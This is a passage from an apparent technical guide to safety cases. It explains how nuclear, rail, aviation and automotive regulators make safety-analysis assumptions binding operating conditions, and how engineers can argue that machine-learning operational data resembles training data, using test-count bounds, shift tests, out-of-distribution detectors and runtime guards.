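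Monitoring suits an assumption that can be false for a while without much harm. The delivery company can be wrong about pedestrians for two weeks and probably injure nobody. The engineers who assumed that their system would never suffer more than two faults cannot rely on monitoring, because the first sign that they were wrong may be an accident.

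## How do regulated industries turn assumptions into binding operating conditions?

If a press is safe only when trained people operate it, the plant can make training a condition of running it. There must then be someone to write the condition, someone to follow it, someone to check compliance, and a consequence for breaches. Regulated industries have met these requirements in different ways.

| Industry | Who writes the condition | Who must obey it | Who inspects | What a breach can cost |
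|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | The plant's operator, with the regulator's approval | The operator | The nuclear regulator | Shutdown, a report, a fine |
| UK nuclear sites | The site's operator; the regulator approves the rules it selects | The operator | The nuclear regulator | Investigation, a report, sometimes prosecution |
| Railways | The equipment supplier, then each company that builds the equipment into something larger | The next company in the chain, and finally those who run the track and trains | An independent assessor before service, the national safety authority afterwards | Loss of permission to operate |
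| Aircraft | The manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | Pilots and airlines | The aviation regulator | A fine, a suspended licence, grounding |
| Cars | The component supplier | The car maker | Mostly the car maker's own assessors | No direct penalty; recalls and lawsuits |

### From an accident analysis to the temperature of a lake

US nuclear power has the most formal of these systems. A company that wants to run a reactor gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report, which calculates what would happen in accidents such as a broken cooling pipe. Each calculation assumes a starting state for the plant, including its power, its pressure and the amount of water in its tanks. An accident could begin at any moment, so the plant must always stay within these assumed values.

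The federal regulation on the subject, 10 CFR 50.36, appears online in eCFR's *Technical specifications*. It requires the applicant to propose operating conditions, called technical specifications, and every reactor licence must include a set derived from the safety analysis. One group, the "limiting conditions for operation", sets the lowest performance of equipment that safe operation needs. The regulation has four criteria for what must go into this group:

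- instruments that detect a serious weakening of the reactor's cooling circuit
- any process variable, design feature or operating restriction that is an initial condition of an accident analysis, where the accident threatens a barrier that holds radioactive material in
- equipment that acts to limit such an accident
- equipment that experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant to public safety

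An assumption about the plant's starting state therefore becomes a condition of the licence if it meets the second criterion. The applicant must also summarise its reasons for the specifications, but under the regulation this summary is not part of the specifications, so it does not bind the operator.

Companies can start from NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), a model set for Westinghouse reactors. It has a section for each system, such as NRC's *Containment Spray and Cooling Systems (Atmospheric and Dual)*. Nearly every section gives the condition the plant must meet, the plant states in which it applies, the action to take if the plant fails to meet it, and the checks on it.

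One section covers the ultimate heat sink, which is the lake, river, sea or cooling tower that finally takes the plant's heat. Its temperature matters because a heat exchanger removes heat at a rate

Q = UA × (T_hot − T_cold)

where UA depends on how the exchanger is built. Suppose the plant's own water is at 120°F and the lake is at 90°F, a difference of 30°F. If the lake warms to 95°F, the difference falls to 25°F and the exchanger removes a sixth less heat. An analysis that assumes a 90°F lake would then overstate the plant's ability to cool itself after an accident.

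| Part of the condition | What the NRC's model requires |
|---|---|
| Limit | Average water temperature of 90°F or less |
| Routine check | Every 24 hours |
| If the water is above 90°F | Confirm every hour that the average over the past 24 hours is 90°F or less |
| Ceiling | A higher figure that each plant sets, based on what its emergency and shutdown equipment can tolerate |
| Time for repair | Seven days, if a cooling tower has lost one fan |
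| Duty to shut down | MODE 3 within 6 hours and MODE 4 within 12 |

The model gives the 90°F limit in brackets, and each plant substitutes its own figure. The modes are defined states of the reactor. According to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, the chain reaction is running in MODES 1 and 2. In MODE 3 it has stopped, but the reactor's water is still at 350°F or more. In MODE 4 the water is cooler.

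Suppose a nuclear plant limits the average temperature of its lake water to 90°F and any single reading to 95°F. On Monday the lake varies between 86°F and 92°F and averages 89°F. The reactor keeps running, and staff check the average every hour while the water is above 90°F. By Thursday the lake varies between 88°F and 94°F, and the average passes 90°F. The operator now has six hours to stop the chain reaction. If a reading had passed 95°F on Monday, the six hours would have started at once, whatever the average.

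In August 2012 the water in Long Island Sound rose above the 75°F limit for Unit 2 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, and the operator shut the unit down for nearly two weeks even though the reactor had no fault. The NRC later raised the limit to 80°F, but only after the company redid the calculation behind the limit and submitted the new analysis.

The NRC's model also contains conditions that depend on what a particular plant has assumed. During refuelling, boron dissolved in the water absorbs neutrons and keeps the chain reaction from restarting, so plain water flowing into the reactor could be dangerous. A plant that has not analysed this accident must secure shut every valve that could admit plain water and check the valves every 31 days. Some plants assume instead that operators would hear a change in the sound made by a neutron detector and respond. The NRC requires those plants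 to keep the audible signal working. If it fails, staff must immediately begin to shut off the sources of plain water.

### Operating rules in the UK

British nuclear sites operate under 36 standard licence conditions, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists in its *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Licence Condition 23 requires the operator to produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify in it the "conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety". Under the condition, these are operating rules, and operations must comply with them at all times.

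The US regulation has criteria for choosing which assumptions become operating conditions, but Licence Condition 23 does not. According to ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, the condition covers every limit in the safety case, explicit or implicit, whether or not the operator has labelled it an operating rule. Leaving an inconvenient assumption in an appendix therefore does not exempt the operator from it.

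ONR also lists the recording of underlying assumptions as a separate type of operating rule, and gives the example of a task's frequency or duration in a probabilistic analysis. If the analysis assumes that a crane passes over a tank of radioactive liquid 20 times a year, for instance, the operator could adopt a rule that limits the crane to 20 passes a year. Without the rule, the crane drivers would have no reason to keep track of the number of passes.

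A good rule also leaves a margin. In one of ONR's examples, analysts have shown that a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, is safe with four canisters of plutonium but cannot show that it is safe with five.

| Limit | Canisters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1 | The rule that staff work to |
| Design basis | 2 | Safety measures must prevent a third canister |
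| Safety limit | 4 | The most that the analysis supports |

A worker who puts a second canister in the glovebox breaks a rule but does not cause an accident. ONR would normally give the rules for one and two canisters the highest grade, because they stop the sequence early.

Operators may also leave the normal limits for a short time. British power stations adopted technical specifications from the US when Sizewell B was built, and later extended them to the older gas-cooled reactors. ONR gives the example of a plant that normally needs four emergency feed pumps. Its specifications might let it run with three for perhaps 24 hours during maintenance, and with two for a shorter time, before it has to shut down. ONR justifies this allowance on the grounds that shutting down has its own risks, because it disturbs the plant and adds to the operators' workload.

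ONR does not approve every rule, but the operator cannot change an approved rule without ONR's agreement. ONR's *Review of regulation under licence condition 23* (2016) found that this created unnecessary work at EDF Energy's reactors, because the company needed approval to change any previously approved rule, however little it mattered for safety. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, from August 2026, bases the choice of rules for approval on how much control ONR thinks necessary.

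This sorting by importance makes the minor rules harder to see. ONR expects the main document to list only the highest category and the operating instructions to cover the rest. It warns that during phased construction, lower-category rules "can easily get lost in the safety documentation". A floor's load limit, set when builders pour the concrete, might be forgotten by the time another contractor installs heavy equipment years later. ONR gives no figure for how often this happens.

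ONR bases enforcement on factors such as the hazard, the loss of control and how far the operator was to blame, so a breach does not automatically lead to prosecution. It also considers how long the breach went undiscovered, which gives operators a reason to check more often than required.

### Railway conditions that travel down a chain

A nuclear operator writes the analysis and runs the plant, so its assumptions stay within one organisation. Railway equipment passes through several organisations. One company makes a train detector, another designs a signalling system around it, a third installs the system at a station, and a fourth runs the station.

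EN 50129, the European standard on safety-related electronic systems for signalling, makes assumptions binding through safety-related application conditions. These are the duties and limits that a supplier's safety case depends on but the supplier cannot fulfil itself. For example, a supplier might require maintenance staff to test a backup circuit every six months. When another company relies on the supplier's safety case, its own case must show that it has fulfilled each condition or carried it forward into its own list of conditions.

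Suppose a signalling system uses ten products with 15 conditions each, 150 in all. If the design fulfils 120 of them, the designer passes the other 30 to the company that runs the track. Dropping a condition would break the rule, but carrying one forward is cheaper than fulfilling it. Companies therefore have an incentive to pass conditions down the chain until they reach maintenance staff and drivers, who can't pass them any further.

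An operating condition that relies on a driver may have no backup. In July 2013, a train approached a curve near Santiago de Compostela in Spain, and only the driver was responsible for slowing it to the 80 km/h limit. The equipment that supervised speed on the high-speed line did not cover the curve, and the older system there did not enforce the limit. The driver had been on the phone to a colleague. The train derailed at about 179 km/h, and about 80 people died. The track operator then replaced the driver's duty with a design change by installing equipment to slow trains before the curve.

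### Limits in the flight manual

An aircraft's flight manual contains operating limitations, such as maximum speeds and weights, which the manufacturer writes and the regulator approves as part of certification. The approved pages must be clearly separate from the rest, so a pilot can tell a limit from advice. US regulations require anyone operating a civil aircraft to comply with these limitations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine an airline or suspend a pilot's certificate for violations.

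Some assumptions bind mechanics instead of pilots. Suppose a main valve fails once in 100,000 hours, and its backup fails once in a million hours without anyone noticing. Losing both would be catastrophic, and regulators expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If mechanics test the backup every T hours, it will have failed unnoticed for an average fraction of about 10⁻⁶ × T/2 of the time. The rate at which the aircraft loses both valves is then roughly

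10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶ × T/2 = 5×10⁻¹² × T per hour

This stays below 10⁻⁹ only if T is 200 hours or less. If an airline tested the backup every 600 hours, the rate would be three times the acceptable one, even if both valves were as reliable as the manufacturer had calculated. For hidden failures like this one, manufacturers can turn the assumed interval into a certification maintenance requirement, which an airline cannot extend on its own authority.

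A maintenance interval that is only recommended can be lengthened over time. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after the threads wore out in a nut that helped control the aircraft's tail. The manufacturer had recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours, but Alaska had extended the interval in steps to eight months, or about 2,550 hours, by 1996. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed insufficient lubrication, and named both the longer interval and the FAA's approval of it as contributing causes. The FAA then ordered airlines to grease the mechanism at least every 650 hours.

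Alaska Airlines and its inspectors had forgotten why the original figure was so low, even though that figure and every extension were on record.

### Car parts without a known car

A chip maker may sell the same chip to several car makers before any of them has designed the steering system that will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, allows the chip maker to develop such a chip as a "safety element out of context". The chip maker assumes what the car will require of the chip and what the rest of the car will do, and designs the chip to fit those assumptions. It then gives its customers a list of assumptions of use, usually in a safety manual.

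A chip maker might assume that a separate circuit, called a watchdog, will cut the power within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding. A car maker that follows the standard must check this assumption when it builds the chip into a car. If the car's watchdog takes 100 milliseconds, the car will travel about 3.6 metres at 130 km/h before the power goes off, instead of 0.36 metres. The car maker can fit a faster watchdog, show that a driver can still control the car during the longer delay, or ask the chip maker to revise its analysis.

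ISO 26262 is voluntary, although car makers commonly require it in contracts. Their own assessors check compliance, and these assessors are more independent for more dangerous functions. European authorities examine the safety concept of electronic steering before they approve a type of vehicle, while US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No regulator routinely compares a chip's assumptions of use with the finished car. A car maker that misses an assumption may not find out until accidents happen, and then it faces a recall or a lawsuit.

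### Passing an assumption through a GSN contract

GSN's modules suit this arrangement because the chip maker and the car maker can write separate arguments and join them later. The chip maker marks a goal as public, for example "The chip never sends a wrong steering command for more than 10 milliseconds". The module's interface then includes that goal and the assumptions in scope for it. The chip maker can publish a smaller interface to protect its design, but SCSC does not let it leave out those assumptions.

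The car maker can cite the chip maker's goal directly, as an away goal, or mark its own goal as one that a contract will support. A contract is a table or a small, separate goal structure that shows how goals in one module support a goal in another. Contracts are useful when the car maker has not chosen a chip yet or may change chips later, because only the contract has to change.

When the car maker links to an away goal, it also asserts that the context of the chip maker's goal is consistent with its own context and assumptions. A contract can include an argument for this consistency. But consistency is a weak test for an assumption, as three invented examples show.

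| Chip maker's assumption | What the car maker's argument contains | Consistent? | Fulfilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip stays below 125°C | A goal that cooling keeps it below 110°C, with test results | Yes | Yes |
| A watchdog cuts the power within 10 milliseconds | A goal that the watchdog acts within 100 milliseconds | No | No |
| Nobody alters the chip's software after assembly | Nothing | Yes | Unknown |

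The last row is the dangerous one because nobody has promised to protect the software. The modules still fit together, since nothing in the car maker's argument contradicts the assumption. EN 50129 would require the car maker either to fulfil this condition or to pass it on, but GSN has no such rule.

For each assumption in the chip maker's interface, the contract's author can add a goal that the assumption is true, supported by an away goal from whoever can show it. The car maker's module would then support the chip maker's argument as well as relying on it. SCSC allows two modules to support each other as long as the argument does not become circular. It would be circular if, for example, the watchdog took its timing from the chip's own clock, because the argument that the watchdog will catch a failed chip would then depend on the chip not having failed.

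Even a complete contract only connects arguments. If a garage later installs different software, the contract will not stop the car.

### What makes a condition effective

Operating conditions have to be measurable. ONR wants limits on quantities that operators can read from their instruments, so a limit on heat flow at the fuel's surface should become limits on pressure and temperature. It also warns inspectors about ambiguous words such as "approximately". Limits have to allow for instrument error and the time between checks. If a temperature can rise by 0.5°F an hour, staff read it every 12 hours, and the thermometer may be wrong by 1°F, the working limit should be 7°F below the limit used in the analysis.

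The technical specifications of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio allowed no leakage through the wall of the reactor's cooling circuit, but the plant's instruments could not check this limit. Staff could measure the total leakage from unidentified sources, which had a separate limit of one gallon a minute. In 2002 workers found that acidic water leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The measured leakage had stayed well below one gallon a minute, so only an inspection of the lid itself could have shown that the plant was breaking the stricter limit. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005.

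A condition also needs someone responsible for it. Under the NRC's model, the plant manager is responsible for the unit's operation and the shift supervisor for command of the control room. If the supervisor leaves the control room while the reactor is running, a licensed senior operator must take over. ONR likewise expects the operator's arrangements to identify who is responsible for complying with each rule. "Only trained staff operate the press" doesn't identify anyone responsible, so everyone at the plant can believe that somebody else is checking.

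The inspector has to compare the plant with the analysis as well as with the rulebook. ONR tells its inspectors to check whether a sample of rules matches the safety case, a link it calls the "golden thread". Millstone's Unit 1 shows what can happen without this comparison. In the 1990s its staff routinely moved the whole reactor core into the storage pool during refuelling, although the safety analysis treated a third of the core as the normal load. NRC inspectors based at the site had not stopped the practice. After George Galatis, an engineer at the company, challenged it, the NRC found many other differences between the Millstone plants and their documents. All three reactors stayed shut for more than two years, and Unit 1 never restarted. In 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million.

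Finally, somebody must be able to stop the operation, preferably without having to persuade anyone first. In the US, shutdown is the default. When a reactor does not meet a limiting condition, eCFR requires the operator to shut it down or take a remedial action that the specifications already permit. If the reactor exceeds one of the more serious safety limits, it must shut down and cannot restart until the NRC agrees. Another rule covers situations that nobody foresaw. The NRC's 1980 wording gave operators one hour to reach hot standby, six more to reach hot shutdown and another 30 to reach cold shutdown. In the UK, Licence Condition 31 allows ONR to order a shutdown.

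Stopping operations usually costs far more than a fine. Millstone's Unit 2 can produce about 870 megawatts, or nearly 21,000 megawatt-hours a day. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the 2012 warm-water shutdown would have cost its owner about $835,000 a day, or $10 million over 12 days, nearly five times the 1997 fine. A loss of this size gives an operator a strong reason to stay within its limits, but also a reason not to look too closely at a reading near the limit. The person who checks the reading should therefore not be the person who answers for the lost output.

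## Can anyone show that operational data resembles training data?

Engineers build a machine learning model by collecting data, training the model on most of it, and holding back the rest for testing. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through an example of road sign recognition and sets aside 20% of the images of each type of sign for internal testing. The score on those images shows how well the model handles new pictures from the same collection. It indicates how well the model will handle pictures from a car on the road only if those pictures resemble the ones in the collection.

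A model trained on unsuitable data will probably perform badly, but it may do well anyway, and a good test would show whether it does. If the test data is also unsuitable, nobody finds out how well the model performs until the system is in use.

Engineers can show that operational data will resemble development data only for conditions they have named and measured, and only at the place and time of the measurement. They can estimate how much the remaining conditions could matter.

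### Which conditions, and how often?

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, in which engineers intend an automated system to work. The international standard ISO 34503 gives a structure for describing a vehicle's ODD, and Hawkins uses that structure for the road sign example. In a GSN argument, the ODD is usually a context element.

An ODD defines whether fog is allowed, but need not include how often to expect it. The operational profile gives the frequency of each condition. Two towns can fall within the same ODD even though one has fog for 1% of its driving hours and the other for 20%. A vehicle tested in the first town would stay within its ODD in the second, but its test score would be a poor guide to its failure rate there.

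Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in development and the data in operation. It may involve new conditions, such as snow in a town that never had any, or a change in how often existing conditions occur.

### Where published arguments put the assumption

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) presents a GSN argument for a camera system that detects objects for a self-driving car. Three elements of the argument concern the resemblance between development and operation. One is an assumption about the operational profile, including the types of object on the road and how often they occur. The other two are goals, the claims that the training data reflects a well-defined environment and that the system copes with distribution shift.

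Burton and colleagues consider distribution shift inevitable in most open environments, partly because other drivers will change their behaviour around self-driving cars. An assumption about the operational profile may therefore be true at release and false a year later. From then on, the safety argument has to rely on its goal about shift.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, turned much of the assumption into requirements that developers must check. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine learning component, with a GSN pattern for each of its six stages. Its data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, of which relevance is the closest to resemblance. For a system that reads X-rays in British hospitals, the developers might require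 images typical of the machines those hospitals use.

Balancing a dataset can make it less like operational data, because developers often want as many examples of a rare class as of a common one so that the model learns both. AMLAS also tells the people who gather verification data, the final test set, to try to break the model and to concentrate on difficult conditions. This is a good way to find faults, but the resulting data contains far more difficult cases than ordinary driving does, so the model's overall score on it is not an estimate of the failure rate in operation.

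The AMLAS pattern for verification also contains a goal, G5.6, that the test platform and test environment are sufficiently representative of the platform the system will run on. The guidance leaves this goal undeveloped, which at least makes the gap visible, but each project has to work out for itself what evidence would be enough.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, avoids much of the difficulty because the system is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator, with a very small ODD. Its developers could generate test data from the same simulated world in which the system operates, which is not possible for a system used on real roads.

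ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, has separate clauses on assurance arguments, data and measures during operation. The clause on operation includes periodic re-evaluation of the argument. The draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 has an annex on distribution shift and out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data. Another annex gives an example of an assurance claim point that supports an assumption.

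Hawkins's road sign example shows how such an argument might look. The vehicle is for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany.

| Requirement on the data | How the example meets it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera, with comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether "comparable" holds in glare or at night |
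| All signs are signs used in the UK | Staff remove the German signs that do not apply | Whether the remaining scenes look like British roads, where traffic keeps left |
| Equal numbers of each type of sign | Staff merge rare types and use fewer of the common ones | How often each sign occurs on the road |
| Every viable combination of conditions appears | Synthetic images make up for a shortage, for example of heavy rain | Whether synthetic rain affects the model as real rain does |

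The requirement about combinations is very demanding. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The 52,000 images, including those set aside for testing, average only about 1,200 for each of the 43 types of sign. Some combinations will never occur, but the real images alone could not cover the rest.

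The developers pay special attention to fog because the vehicle's sensors handle it badly. They add artificial haze to images and find that the chosen model keeps its required score up to a haze setting of 0.5. To use this result, someone still has to work out how many metres of visibility that setting corresponds to and how often British drivers meet thicker fog.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure prove

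The arithmetic begins with the ideal case, in which every test is an independent random sample from operation. If the system fails with probability p each time, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which for large n gives the limit of about 3/n already used for monitoring rare events, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.1%.

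Now suppose the tests are not a fair sample of operation. Divide the conditions into types, and for each type c let t_c be its share of the tests, q_c its share of operation, and p_c the failure rate in that condition. The failure rates in testing and in operation are

P_test = Σ t_c p_c

P_op = Σ q_c p_c = Σ (q_c / t_c) t_c p_c

Each term in the second sum is the matching term in the first, multiplied by q_c / t_c. If R is the largest of these ratios, then

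P_op ≤ R × P_test

so the bound can grow by up to the largest ratio between a condition's frequency in operation and its frequency in the tests.

Suppose 30 of the 3,000 tests were in fog, and the vehicle then operates in a town where 20% of driving is in fog.

| Condition | Tests, all passed | Share of tests | Share of operation | Ratio | Bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 30 | 1% | 20% | 20 | 10% |
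| Clear | 2,970 | 99% | 80% | 0.81 | 0.10% |

Bounding each condition separately and then weighting by its share of operation gives

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 0.10% ≈ 2.1%

which is about 21 times the figure that the 3,000 clean tests seemed to support. Each of the two bounds has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so both are right with at least 90% confidence.

The ratio formula gives almost the same answer, 20 × 0.1% = 2.0%, with 95% confidence. This answer is slightly lower because the formula does not allow the failure rates in clear weather and fog to both be at their upper limits. The worst case it allows is a vehicle that never fails in clear weather and fails one time in ten in fog. Such a vehicle would pass all 30 fog tests about 4% of the time.

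Another 100,000 failure-free tests in clear weather would leave the bound at 2.0%, because all of the remaining uncertainty is about fog. Another 570 failure-free tests in fog, for a total of 600, would bring it back to 0.1%.

Tests that leave out a condition put no bound on the failure rate in that condition, since their results are compatible with a vehicle that always fails there. If snow makes up 1% of operation and none of the tests, it could add one percentage point to the failure rate, ten times the 0.1% from the original calculation. The tests put no limit on the overall failure rate if nobody knows how common snow will be.

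All of this assumes that fog in the tests was like fog in the town. If the tests took place in thin mist, the 30 results are weak evidence about a night when the driver cannot see the kerb. Dividing fog into thin, moderate and dense would deal with this, but it would leave fewer tests in each category. The tests must also be independent. A vehicle that misses a sign in one video frame will often miss it in the next, so 3,000 frames from 100 drives may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and 100 tests without a failure can bound the failure rate no lower than 3%.

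Knowing the operational profile greatly reduces the testing needed. AMLAS gives the example of 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. If the developers know how often each combination occurs, 3,000 tests in the right proportions without a failure are enough to bound the overall failure rate at 0.1%. To get the same bound for any mix of combinations, they need 3,000 tests of each one without a failure, or about 50 million in total.

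### How much performance has been lost?

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a data set can produce one that differs from the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for a well-known collection of labelled photographs by closely following the original procedure. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to a bias in how the new images were chosen. If researchers trying to copy a data set can introduce such a difference without noticing, the developers of a car should expect larger differences between their training images and what the car's cameras record on the road.

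A well-known medical case is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the US company Epic supplied to hundreds of hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study's main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it (0.5 for random guessing).

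| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Area under the curve that Epic reported | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Area under the curve at Michigan | 0.63 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Sepsis cases the tool caught at its alert threshold | 843 (33%) |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Alerts that were for sepsis | 12% |

Part of this gap comes from the definition of sepsis rather than from different patients. Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, and a model scores better against the definition its developers used. Either way, the published score did not describe how the tool would perform on the wards of a hospital that bought it.

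*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias et al., 2025) reports similar gaps. The researchers constructed test cases of patients in severe danger, and models that predict deaths in hospital failed to recognise 66% of the injuries. Because the researchers made up the cases, the figure is not a failure rate for any real hospital. It is closer to the fog bound in the example above, since an ordinary test set may contain too few such patients to reveal the problem.

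*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), a study with 1,298 participants, compared how the same language models performed when tested directly and when used by members of the public. Given ten written medical scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the models to work through the scenarios named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people without the models. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but much of the loss came from the conversation. People left out details that the written scenarios contained, so what they typed did not resemble the complete descriptions in the test. They also sometimes misunderstood the replies or ignored good suggestions.

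These cases show that the loss can be large and that a developer's own test may not reveal it. Researchers chose them while looking for problems, so they do not show how much a typical system loses.

### Testing for a shift

Engineers can compare a batch of operational data with the development data. Images have too many pixels to compare directly, so a shift test first reduces each image to a few numbers, often by passing it through a neural network. It then compares the distribution of each number in the two batches. A common statistic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the test reports a shift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several ways of reducing the data and found that the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best.

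Such a test would easily catch the change from 1% fog to 20%. In a sample of 200 images, the engineers would expect two with fog but find about 40.

A test that reports no shift is much weaker evidence. The test assumes that the two batches are alike unless the difference is clear, so a small sample makes it more likely to report no shift. A safety case needs to assume that they differ until there is evidence that they are alike. Suppose a system always fails in some condition that makes up 0.1% of operation. That condition alone would account for the whole 0.1% failure rate allowed by the 3,000 tests, yet a sample of 500 operational images would contain no example of it about 61% of the time.

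Very large samples cause the opposite problem, where the test detects differences that do not affect safety, such as a slightly bluer sky. Someone then has to check whether the model's failure rate has changed, which requires correct answers for at least some of the operational data.

The right answer can change even when the inputs do not. In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most streets with street lighting from 30 mph to 20 mph. Such a street without speed signs looked the same in pictures before and after the change, so a model that had learned to infer 30 mph from them became wrong, and no comparison of images could have revealed the error.

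### Detecting one unfamiliar input

A shift test needs a batch of data, but a car must check immediately whether each image is unlike anything in its training data. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors use the model's confidence in its answer. Others measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation, or use a second model trained to estimate how probable the input is. AMLAS suggests monitoring inputs this way to check that they stay close to the training data.

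The methods can fail badly on easy cases. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models to estimate the probability of images of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of images they had learned from.

False alarms also limit a detector's usefulness. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. A car that stopped at every alarm would be useless and could endanger the traffic behind it.

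Even a better detector would also miss some differences between operational and training data. Suppose a detector lets through 95% of familiar inputs, and only inputs from that 95% occur in a particular town. The town's data differs from the training data because the other 5% is missing, but the detector will never raise an alarm there. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee to do better than chance unless somebody specifies which kinds of unfamiliar data matter.

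In the fog example, the training data contained some fog, so each foggy picture may look familiar. A detector that examines pictures one at a time may therefore not raise an alarm even when fog becomes 20 times more common. A team that relies on such a detector also needs a shift test on batches of pictures.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that a detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot be learned from data in several general settings, including when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and identified narrower settings in which it can. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that common detectors rely on a model's uncertainty or the distance between its internal features, which measure something other than unfamiliarity. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently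 call an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. They found that larger models and more data do not remove the problem.

Despite these proofs, a detector may work well against unfamiliar inputs that the developers anticipated, such as images from a dirty lens, and they can test how well it does. But a safety case cannot use a detector as evidence that every unfamiliar input will cause an alarm. Somebody still has to list the kinds of input that matter, and that list may be incomplete, just as a list of hazards may be.

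### Guards that keep the system inside its tested conditions

A more reliable approach is to measure the conditions themselves. If a pedestrian detector has only been tested in daylight, the car can carry a light sensor and hand control to the driver when the light falls below a set level, as in an AMLAS example. The car then enforces the assumption that the system operates only in daylight, much as a reactor's specifications turn the assumed temperature of a lake into a limit.

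*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends components like this, called runtime guards, because engineers cannot yet understand a learned model well enough to verify it in the traditional way. A guard can be simple enough to verify. It may also need only a few measurements, just as operators monitor a reactor's core through flows, temperatures, pressures and nuclear activity, without a detailed picture of the inside.

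A guard does not have to be perfect, but the drives it wrongly allows can push the failure rate above the bound. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 requested drives are at night and the light sensor wrongly allows three of them. If the system, which was not tested at night, failed on all three, it would fail on about 0.4% of the 703 drives that take place, about four times the 0.1% that 3,000 daytime tests could support. The engineers can test the sensor on its own, which is much easier than testing the pedestrian detector in every kind of darkness.

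Some guards check the system's output, so they depend much less on whether the input is familiar. A radar could stop the car whenever there is an obstacle within the car's braking distance, whatever the camera detects. The radar and the camera may still fail for the same reason, such as dense rain.

Refusing to operate also has drawbacks. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand. As a sensible precaution, the system rejected images that were not good enough to grade. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images, partly because nurses often took the photographs in poor light. Patients with rejected images could be sent to a specialist at another hospital, which for some meant a long journey.

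A safety case that relies on a light sensor to hand control to the driver at dusk also assumes that the driver will take over in time. That assumption needs evidence, because the driver may have stopped paying attention an hour earlier.

### Making the assumption small enough to check

The most direct evidence comes from testing the system where it will work. In a shadow deployment, one of the testing methods in AMLAS, the new system runs on live data while an established system or a person makes the decisions. If the delivery company in an earlier example ran its new software this way in its own town, each drive would be a sample from operation, and the 3/n rule would apply without any correction for shift.

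However, the sample covers only the period of the trial. A trial from March to May contains no icy mornings. A trial also can't include changes that the system itself will cause. For example, pedestrians who see a human driver during the trial may behave differently once the seat is empty.

An author can then replace the broad assumption that operational data resembles training data with several narrower statements:

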